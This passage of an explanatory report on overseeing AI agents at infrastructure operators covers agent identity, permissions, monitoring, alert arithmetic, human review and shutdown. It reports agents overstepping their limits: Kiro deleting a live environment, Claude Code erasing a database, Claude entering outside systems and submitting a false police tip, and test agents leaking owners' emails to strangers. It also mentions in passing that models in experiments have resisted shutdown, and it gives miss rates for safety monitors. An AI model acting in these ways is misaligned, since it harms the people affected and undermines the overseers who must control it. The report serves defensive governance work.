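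Suppose instead that all three agents use one account called "finance-bot". The log still gives the order of events, but it no longer shows whether three agents acted or one. It also cannot prove that a separate check took place, because the invoice agent could have written the approval itself. The payment system cannot require approval from the checking agent, since every request comes from finance-bot. If three vendors supplied the agents, each can blame the other two. The utility cannot cancel the invoice agent's access without stopping all payments. The vendors' internal records might fill some of these gaps, if the vendors kept them and agree to share them.

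Because the finance manager authorises each agent directly, the invoice agent doesn't need the power to pay. If it had to pass that power to another agent, as an agent does with a sub-agent, it would first need to hold the power itself, and deceiving that one agent could then be enough to empty the account.

Better-chosen permissions would have prevented this fraud, and an investigator can use the log to find the permissions that allowed it. Separate identities would not have prevented it, because every action was within its agent's permissions. Spotting a suspicious change of bank details is a job for monitoring.

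### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a dispute about permissions of this kind after an outage. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. The Decoder summarises the newspaper's account in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment in which the system ran. AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who used them and given them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

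Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that an account can use, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

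The two accounts differ on who should have prevented the outage. If the Financial Times account is right, that responsibility lay mainly with the managers who let agents inherit engineers' permissions and skip the second approval. Kiro's designers should also explain why their product responded to a request for changes by deleting a live environment. If Amazon's account is right, the responsibility lay with whoever configured the role, and perhaps with the engineer who used it. Amazon was both vendor and operator, so no other company is to blame on either account. The accounts also differ on whether Amazon needed to correct one role or change its rules for agents in general.

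Amazon's next step fits the broader diagnosis better. It made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use, which added the second approval that was reportedly missing. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that does not show a person would have been equally likely to do so. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its replies contained no figures. Engadget reports that Amazon managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro. That goal would have put more agents to work under permissions meant for people.

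Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. NIST warns that agents that ask too often train users to click "allow" by reflex. A second person who reviews only the dangerous changes is more likely to read them. Deleting a live environment could also require a separate, short-lived credential that an engineer's ordinary role does not include.

The same argument arose in March 2026 after outages of Amazon's shopping website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) recounts press reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. People can argue indefinitely about whether AI "caused" an outage,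 but they have less to argue about if the log shows which agent sent the command and under whose permission.

Nolan also describes a smaller case in which the agent's role is undisputed. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. Giving the agent a credential without permission to delete the live database would have prevented the loss despite the agent's error.

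### Obeying people who are not the owner

An agent with suitable permissions can still take orders from the wrong person. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a human owner, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could use their tools without restriction and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

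The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including running commands, transferring files and listing directories, provided the requests did not look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The agents sometimes refused requests. One would not arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, although it disclosed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

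Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Their agents had far more freedom than a utility should allow, but the failures do not seem to depend on that freedom. Any agent that reads a mailbox can be asked to reveal the contents, and these agents judged requests mainly by whether they looked suspicious.

Giving the agent an identity does not solve this problem, because the agent disclosed the emails under its own identity and with access it was meant to have. The operator must also verify, outside the model, who is making each request. The software around the model can authenticate the sender of each message and obtain an access token that covers only what both the agent and that sender may do. The mail server then rejects a stranger's request, even if the model tries to carry it out. Security engineers call the underlying weakness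 the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them. The log must also record who made each request.

This remedy does not help if the owner asks for a summary of today's emails and one of them contains hidden instructions. The requester really is the owner, so the token will permit whatever the owner may do. Each task therefore still needs narrow permissions.

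### Identifiers that outsiders can read

The measures described so far work inside one organisation, but Alan Chan and co-authors have also proposed ways for outsiders to recognise an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends identifiers that tell other parties when an agent is involved, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each instance of a system, roughly one running copy, an identifier linked to information such as past incidents. Chan and co-authors think identifiers are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds identity binding, which connects an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible.

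The binding is the useful part for someone an agent has harmed. The dialysis patient would learn little from an identifier that led only to a product name. The proposals also give operators a reason to want identifiers, because banks and websites could refuse agents without them.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they studied do not tell outsiders by default that they are AI. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites, and some agents presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents, and had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30. Business customers may learn more under contract, but that does not help third parties affected by the agents.

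In the United States, the most important official work on standards is NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a laboratory demonstration of how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, followed by a practical guide. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources because a company can control and observe its own agents much more easily. An identifier of the kind Chan and co-authors propose would matter most for those outside agents.

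The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which summarises a conference session on 10 November, describes the demonstration as still being planned. In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had released its own guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. Operators therefore have plenty of advice and mature building blocks, but no finished NIST guide to agent identity that a regulator could use to check their work.

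Governments have the same problem with their own agents. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

### Privacy, cost and unregistered agents

A complete log endangers privacy. Aldmoor's log would hold suppliers' bank details, customers' messages and a minute-by-minute record of what employees asked the agents to do. The utility can reduce the risk by keeping documents in a separate store with tighter access and putting only a reference and a fingerprint in the log. It can then delete the documents earlier than the log. But an investigator who arrives after the deletion will know that the agent read email 5512 but not what the email contained, so the utility should keep the documents on which high-impact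 actions were based for longer.

Public identifiers raise a different privacy problem. If a person's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, companies can combine its visits into a profile of the person. Frequently changing the identifier would prevent this, as long as a trusted party kept the link to the owner and released it only after harm or on a court's order. That party would then hold a lot of sensitive information, and Chan and co-authors acknowledge that visibility measures can concentrate power and threaten privacy.

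The amount of storage a log needs depends on what the operator keeps. Records like those in the payment table, at an assumed two kilobytes each, would take up about 35 megabytes for all 17,600 actions of the Hugging Face break-in. Adding 400 kilobytes of text from the model's working context to each record would bring the total to about seven gigabytes. Much of that text repeats from one step to the next, and the six agencies warn that its volume makes useful signals harder to find. An operator can record the short fields for every action and store each repeated passage once.

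A utility will probably spend more on adapting old equipment than on storing logs. Many industrial controllers use Modbus, a 1979 protocol whose original form cannot check who sent a command. These controllers cannot read a certificate or refuse an expired token, so the utility has to put a gateway in front of each one and close every other route to it, including those maintenance engineers rely on. For a small water company, this may cost more than the agent saves, which would be a good reason not to give the agent control of the pumps.

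The strongest objection is that this system misses agents that have no identity of their own. If an employee installs an agent on a laptop and lets it use their own account, the nightly comparison will find no new key. NIST notes that such local agents impersonate the user and make a central register hard to maintain. It expects consumers to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy, and the same is probably true of employees. If registering an agent takes five minutes and gives it working access, while an employee's own account cannot reach the pump controls without a physical security key, few people will have a reason to bypass the register.

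Attackers will not register their agents, however easy the process is, but the utility can still set its most important systems to reject any software without a registered key. An unregistered agent at the pump gateway then gets no further than any other intruder. The register will remain incomplete for email, the web and anywhere else people work through ordinary accounts, so the operator should not present it to a regulator as a full count.

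## Monitoring agents in operation

Aldmoor's log of the fraudulent £18,400 payment was accurate, but nobody looked at it until the real contractor asked for its money two weeks later. Monitoring means checking what agents do, and what happens as a result, early enough to limit any harm.

### What an operator can watch

An agent's actions are the easiest thing to watch because each one already passes through the scaffolding and leaves a log entry. The utility could have stopped the fraud with a rule that, after an agent changes a supplier's bank details, the payment system holds all payments to the new account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a known number. This rule doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the email looked genuine.

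Privilege changes are much rarer. The authorisation server records every new permission, and Aldmoor's pressure agent should need none between its owner's reviews. The utility can therefore have someone investigate each one, including any that an employee granted in a hurry to finish a task.

Neither kind of record would have raised suspicion on the night before the missed dialysis, because the agent stayed within its permissions and only the result in the water network was wrong. A pressure sensor on the hill would have shown the drop within minutes, nearly four hours before residents got up. Such a sensor detects a bad result whether an agent, a burst pipe or an engineer's typing error caused it, but it does not help with actions that do their damage immediately.

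An agent's behaviour can also drift after its supplier updates the model, even if no single action looks wrong. The operator can detect this by comparing the agent's behaviour before and after the update. Suppose Aldmoor's agent lowered the pressure on three nights in ten before an update, and on seven of the ten nights after it. If nothing had changed and the nights were independent, the agent would lower the pressure on seven or more nights in only about one in a hundred such periods. The utility would have good reason to look at those nights, though the explanation might be harmless, such as a wet week that reduced demand for water. If the supplier updates the model every few days, there may never be enough nights to compare.

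### Why no single party sees everything

The developer of a hosted model is well placed to notice a fault that appears at hundreds of customers, but it does not know that there is a care home on Aldmoor's hill. The utility cannot tell whether other utilities have had the same trouble. The lawyer Htin warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that non-disclosure agreements and deployers' internal logs can hide failures from the developers who might fix them.

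The people harmed may have the clearest evidence and be the least able to interpret it. Staff at the care home know at six that the top-floor taps are dry, but they do not know that an agent changed a pump setting at 02:10, and the employee who takes their complaint may not know either. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose giving each party its own view of one shared record. Operators would see current warnings, auditors would see permissions and policy versions, and affected outsiders would see the action that concerned them, the organisation responsible and a way to have the action corrected. A common action number would link these views, so Aldmoor's call centre could match a complaint from the hill to the change at 02:10.

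### Approval, live supervision and review afterwards

Requiring approval before an action can prevent any harm, even irreversible harm, but the agent has to wait and somebody has to pay attention. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend placing checkpoints only where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, or would affect people other than the user. They also say the approval screen should show the proposed change, the records it affects and what remains uncertain. Aldmoor's one-line screen did not show that the search had covered only one district.

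Under live supervision, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person or program watches and can step in. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, a way to halt agents, and approval points for higher-risk work. People are often too slow to supervise this way, because an agent can issue its next command before they have finished reading the last one.

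A program can check all of an agent's commands before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company uses in its own test environments to sort actions into safe and dangerous. When a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Coding agents now come with similar checks. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier once stopped an agent inside the company from shutting down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs.

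Review afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, but it can cover far more material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by the end of July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered outside systems without authorisation. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

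People would have needed more than 400 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each, so Anthropic had little choice but to have a model read them. But Claude may overlook in a transcript whatever it overlooked while doing the task.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which two are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

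real alerts = 0.90 × 2 = 1.8

false alarms = 0.01 × 9,998 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are real = 1.8 ÷ 101.8 ≈ 1.8%

The operator gets about 102 alerts a day, of which fewer than two are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 8.5 hours, more than a working day for one person. Staff dismiss about 56 false alarms for every real alert, and the monitor still misses one harmful action every five days. Catching every harmful action would add only 0.2 real alerts a day, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would cut review time by more than four hours a day.

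The workload falls sharply if the monitor examines only high-impact actions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions are payments, deletions, pump changes and the like, and both harmful actions are among them. The operator then gets about seven alerts a day and can review them in 34 minutes.

| What the operator checks | Alerts or items a day | Harmful actions among them | Review time | Harmful actions missed a day |
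|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions, with the monitor | 102 | 1.8 | 8.5 hours | 0.2 |
| 500 high-impact actions, with the monitor | 7 | 1.8 | 34 minutes | 0.2 |
| The same, but one harmful action is outside the 500 | 6 | 0.9 | 29 minutes | 1.1 |
| 500 high-impact actions, all read by staff | 500 | 2 | 42 hours | Depends on the staff |
| All 10,000 actions, with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode | 42 | 1.7 | 3.5 hours | 0.3 |

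The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. A change to a supplier's bank details can look like routine data entry, and if the operator classes it that way, the monitor never examines it. Random spot checks are a weak remedy. A reviewer who read 20 of the other 9,500 actions each day would take 475 days on average to find a harmful action that occurs once a day. It is more useful to consider the worst outcome each type of action could lead to.

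The last row of the table uses figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier's quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless commands. A slower second stage, which rechecked the flagged commands, reduced this to 0.4%, but the two stages together let through 17% of dangerous ones. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real commands, but the miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous ones, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

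In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An infrastructure operator may do better, because a monitor can check a pump change against a written scope more easily than it can interpret a request to "clean up" some files.

### How well people oversee agents

These calculations assume that staff recognise a real alert when they open it. If they recognise only half of real alerts, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, staff will act on 45% of all harmful actions.

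There are long-standing reasons to doubt that people will do much better. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system even when other evidence contradicts it. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot guide during a simulated fire instead of leaving by a marked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Another is that people who only watch a system become worse at noticing when something goes wrong. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not check their engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle was malfunctioning.

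Coding agents now provide more direct evidence than staged fires or cockpits, which are not much like approval screens. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, while an earlier company post gave 93%. High approval rates do not prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and deserve approval.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

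Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, so an engineer on a live system might catch more. The low stakes do less to explain the decline during a session, because they were the same throughout.

People do much better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were there. Even so, only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the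 gap is due to threats being rarer in Anthropic's test. A utility's reviewers are more like Anthropic's testers, since nearly everything they see is fine.

People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many probably reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger, but they have at least read it.

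Some users stop approving individual commands. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The company's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and the most experienced users in more than 40%. Part of this increase may reflect the default, since Claude Code at that time asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

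Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual, which would mean they supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The number of interruptions does not show how many harmful actions these users missed.

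Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include changes to Aldmoor's pumps. Its experiment suggests that they will review badly unless they see few requests and each one gives them something to judge.

An operator can test its reviewers by having the approval system occasionally show them a fake dangerous request. The system discards the request whatever the reviewer answers. If Aldmoor's engineers caught 45 of 50 fake requests, their true detection rate would probably be between about 79% and 96%. A regulator would learn more from that result than from thousands of genuine approvals.

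### What published designs leave out

Anyone choosing an agent would want to know where it stops for approval and what happens after a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo looked for this information in 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 technical, security and governance sources) and recorded which safeguards each document described clearly.

| Safeguard | Documents that describe it clearly, out of 63 |
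|---|---|
| Monitoring or a record of actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery after a harmful action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Many of the other documents mentioned these safeguards without enough detail. For example, 40 referred to some form of human review or verification but did not fully specify when it took place or which actions it covered. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and rerunning the same model did not automatically count as an independent check.

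Shi and DiFranzo argue that a detailed record can become a substitute for accountability, because it leaves users to find and prove errors after it is too late to prevent them. The study's counts give this argument only limited support. One person coded the documents, which were not a random sample, and many of the papers would not be expected to describe safeguards. Working systems may have unpublished controls. But the study does show that a utility could rarely learn from such documents how an agent's checkpoints work, so it would have to ask the vendor.

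### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, it filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

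CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

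The incident happened during a developer's evaluations or internal use, not at an operator. Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. It rates the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. A single case at a developer doesn't show how often operators' agents do such things.

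The case is still a clear example of divided evidence. Anthropic had the records of what its model had done, and the police had the tip, but apparently nobody connected the two for more than two months. The same can happen whenever an operator's agent acts on another organisation's website. A checkpoint before the model submitted any form to a live site would have prevented the tip, and the police could have used an identifier attached to the submission to find out whom to call.

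In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to see how well AI companies oversee their own agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements. The proposal covers AI developers, so it would not show how a water company oversees its agents.

### Legal duties to monitor and keep logs

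For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and deployers must keep theirs for at least as long. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities within set deadlines. These duties apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027.

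A deployer monitors according to the provider's instructions, so if those never mention pressure on the hill, Aldmoor could follow them fully and still miss the harm. The six-month minimum for keeping records may also be too short. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, by which time an organisation that kept its records for the minimum period could have deleted them.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Htin objects that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. This is a little unfair to the Act, which names automation bias and requires deployers to choose competent, trained people. But the Act sets no minimum for how many dangerous actions those people must catch,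 so a utility could train its reviewers and document their authority, and they could still miss nearly all of those actions.

California's Senate Bill 833, still a proposal when Htin discussed it, would require real-time monitoring and a person's approval before AI carries out actions in critical infrastructure. If operators had to review all 10,000 daily actions in the earlier example, at five minutes each, they would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. Those reviewers would face long runs of harmless requests, and after such runs Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty. Limiting the rule to the 500 high-impact actions would reduce the need to five or six reviewers.

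## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Once a monitor or an employee notices that an agent is doing harm, the operator has to stop the agent and then repair the damage. Switching off the model is rarely enough, because the agent works through other systems that may keep following its instructions. Some of its actions also cannot be undone.

### What each way of stopping leaves running

Suppose Aldmoor Water has another agent that corrects customers' billing records, and the agent starts entering wrong meter readings. The mildest response is to pause the task, so that the scaffolding stops prompting the model for the next step. At the other extreme, the utility can cut off the model by closing its account with the supplier or, for an open-weight model, shutting down its own server.

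| Method | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | The next step of that task | Other tasks; sub-agents already at work; jobs waiting in other systems |
| Switch off all the agent's tasks and triggers | New work by that agent | Sub-agents that run separately; waiting jobs |
| Cancel its credentials | New tokens for the operator's systems | Tokens already issued, until they expire; waiting jobs; the model itself |
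| Block its network access | Requests that have to cross the block | Jobs that other systems have already accepted; programs on the same side of the block |
| Cut off the model | New decisions by every agent that uses it, including harmless ones | Commands already sent; scripts the agent has scheduled; scaffolding that switches to a second model |

Waiting jobs are easy to overlook. If the billing agent sends two changes a second and the database applies only 1.5, 210 changes are waiting after seven minutes. If staff stop the agent at that point, the database will keep applying changes for 140 seconds. Staff can freeze or delete these jobs, but unless each one carries the agent's identifier, they will delete their colleagues' work too.

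Tokens cause a longer delay because many systems accept a signed token after checking only its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. Cancelling the agent's account on that server has no effect on these systems until the token expires. A system that checks with the server on every request can refuse the agent immediately, but it is slower and stops working if the server fails.

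Sub-agents may hold their own tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn that operators cannot always see the sub-agents an agent creates or the chains of delegation it follows. If the authorisation server has kept a grant chain, it can find and cancel all of these tokens.

It is usually best to remove the agent's write access first and leave its read access and logging in place, because a complete network block may also cut off the monitoring and commands that staff need for repairs. Staff can then freeze the queue, cancel the sub-agents' tokens and watch the database until no more changes arrive, which is the only one of these steps that shows directly that the stop has worked. Models in some experiments have acted to avoid being shut down, so the agent's own credentials should not give it access to the stop controls.

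Guidance for governments has begun to cover how to stop agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells public bodies to have kill switches and rollback so they can halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. It also warns that agents can keep their access if nobody decommissions them properly.

### How many changes an agent can make before it stops

The number of changes depends on how fast the agent works and how long each part of the response takes:

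*N* = *r* × (*d* + *c* + *t*)

Here *r* is the agent's rate of writing, *d* is the time to detect the problem, *c* is the time to decide to stop the agent, and *t* is how long its token stays valid after that decision. The billing agent makes two writes a second. Staff take four minutes to notice the problem and three to decide, so the agent makes 840 writes before anyone acts.

| How the agent's access ends | Longest time at work | Writes, at most | Time to check them at one minute each |
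|---|---|---|---|
| The database refuses it at once | 7 minutes | 840 | 14 hours |
| Its five-minute token expires | 12 minutes | 1,440 | 24 hours |
| Its 60-minute token expires | 67 minutes | 8,040 | 134 hours |

These are maximums, because the agent may have renewed its token just before the decision. If the decision comes at a random moment, half the token's life remains on average, and the totals fall to 1,140 and 4,440.

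Replacing 60-minute tokens with five-minute ones therefore prevents up to 6,600 writes, while detecting the problem two minutes sooner prevents 240. Once tokens are short-lived, though, most of the remaining writes happen while people are still noticing the problem and deciding what to do. An automatic limit can stop the agent before they act. For example, a database that blocks the agent after 100 writes in any ten minutes would stop it after 50 seconds at this speed. Such a limit will also interrupt legitimate work on a busy day, and staff may respond by raising it until it no longer provides any protection.

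The number of writes is only a rough measure of harm, since a single command can delete a whole database.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. Suppose an agent is discharging a large battery to relieve an overloaded line on a winter evening. If the operator shuts off the agent and the battery stops discharging, the line has to carry the full load. It may overheat, and its automatic protection will then disconnect it, cutting power to everyone it supplies.

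The effect of an agent stopping may be less visible in a hospital. If an agent that reads laboratory results and passes the urgent ones to a doctor stops, the results keep arriving, and each ward may assume from the lack of messages that none are urgent.

Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without warning before the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official US-Canadian investigation found that control-room staff did not know for more than an hour that they were no longer receiving alarms.

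An operator may not get to choose when its agent stops. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), republished with a new introduction, describes how Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, a hosting company, on 20 May 2026 and took Railway offline. A faulty update can stop systems just as abruptly, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. An operator therefore needs a manual or simpler automatic way to run the service, even if it never expects to switch the agent off.

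The fallback must start automatically and lead to a state that engineers chose beforehand. Without one, Aldmoor's pump controller would keep the last setting the agent sent. Engineers can fit the controller with a watchdog timer, a device common in industrial control. The agent's software sends the controller a signal every minute, and if three in a row fail to arrive, the controller slowly raises the pressure to the daytime setting and calls the duty engineer. Higher pressure at night might burst an old pipe, but the care home would have water. Because an agent can make bad decisions while still sending its signal, the command to stop the agent should trigger the same change.

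The six agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person, and that systems keep part of their function when something fails. The first recommendation suits office work better than the battery, which should keep discharging at its last safe rate until somebody takes over.

The people taking over need a list of what the agent left unfinished and access that does not depend on its credentials, and there must be enough of them to handle the work. If the hospital's agent reads 240 results an hour and one nurse can read 60, the backlog after an hour is 180 results, and the last of them will wait three hours. The hospital has to decide in advance whether to call in three more nurses or have one nurse read only the kinds of test that can reveal an emergency.

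An operator can test how well a service copes without its agent by cutting the agent off during an ordinary shift, with supervisors standing by, without telling the staff on duty the exact minute. The useful measurements are how long the service takes to become steady and how large the backlog grows. A regulator could ask for the dates of these tests and the faults they exposed, and if they exposed none, the tests were probably too easy.

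### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because it could not stop a program quickly enough. The program was conventional software with no AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

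Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and never retested Power Peg.

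On the morning of 1 August, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. While handling 212 customer orders, Power Peg sent millions of orders to the market without detecting that the customer orders were complete. The orders it sent produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it owned and shares it owed. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million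 limit would have tripped almost immediately.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight would have lost much less money if it had stopped the router before looking for the fault. Returning an agent to an earlier version can also be risky, as it was here, because the old software may mishandle settings or data that have changed since.

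The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An agent's written scope could similarly set a threshold for stopping it, so that a junior engineer does not have to argue for a stop during an incident.

### Stop functions and limits in trading rules

The United States already had a rule for such cases, the market access rule of 2010. As SEC staff explain it, brokers must block orders that would take them or a customer over pre-set credit or capital limits. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period. The Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires brokers to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so they cannot simply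 rely on their customers' software to catch errors.

Knight thought it complied with the rule. In its first review, it listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself failed. Its chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that the controls did comply. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, now advises firms to check whether their limits would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios and to keep evidence of why they chose those limits.

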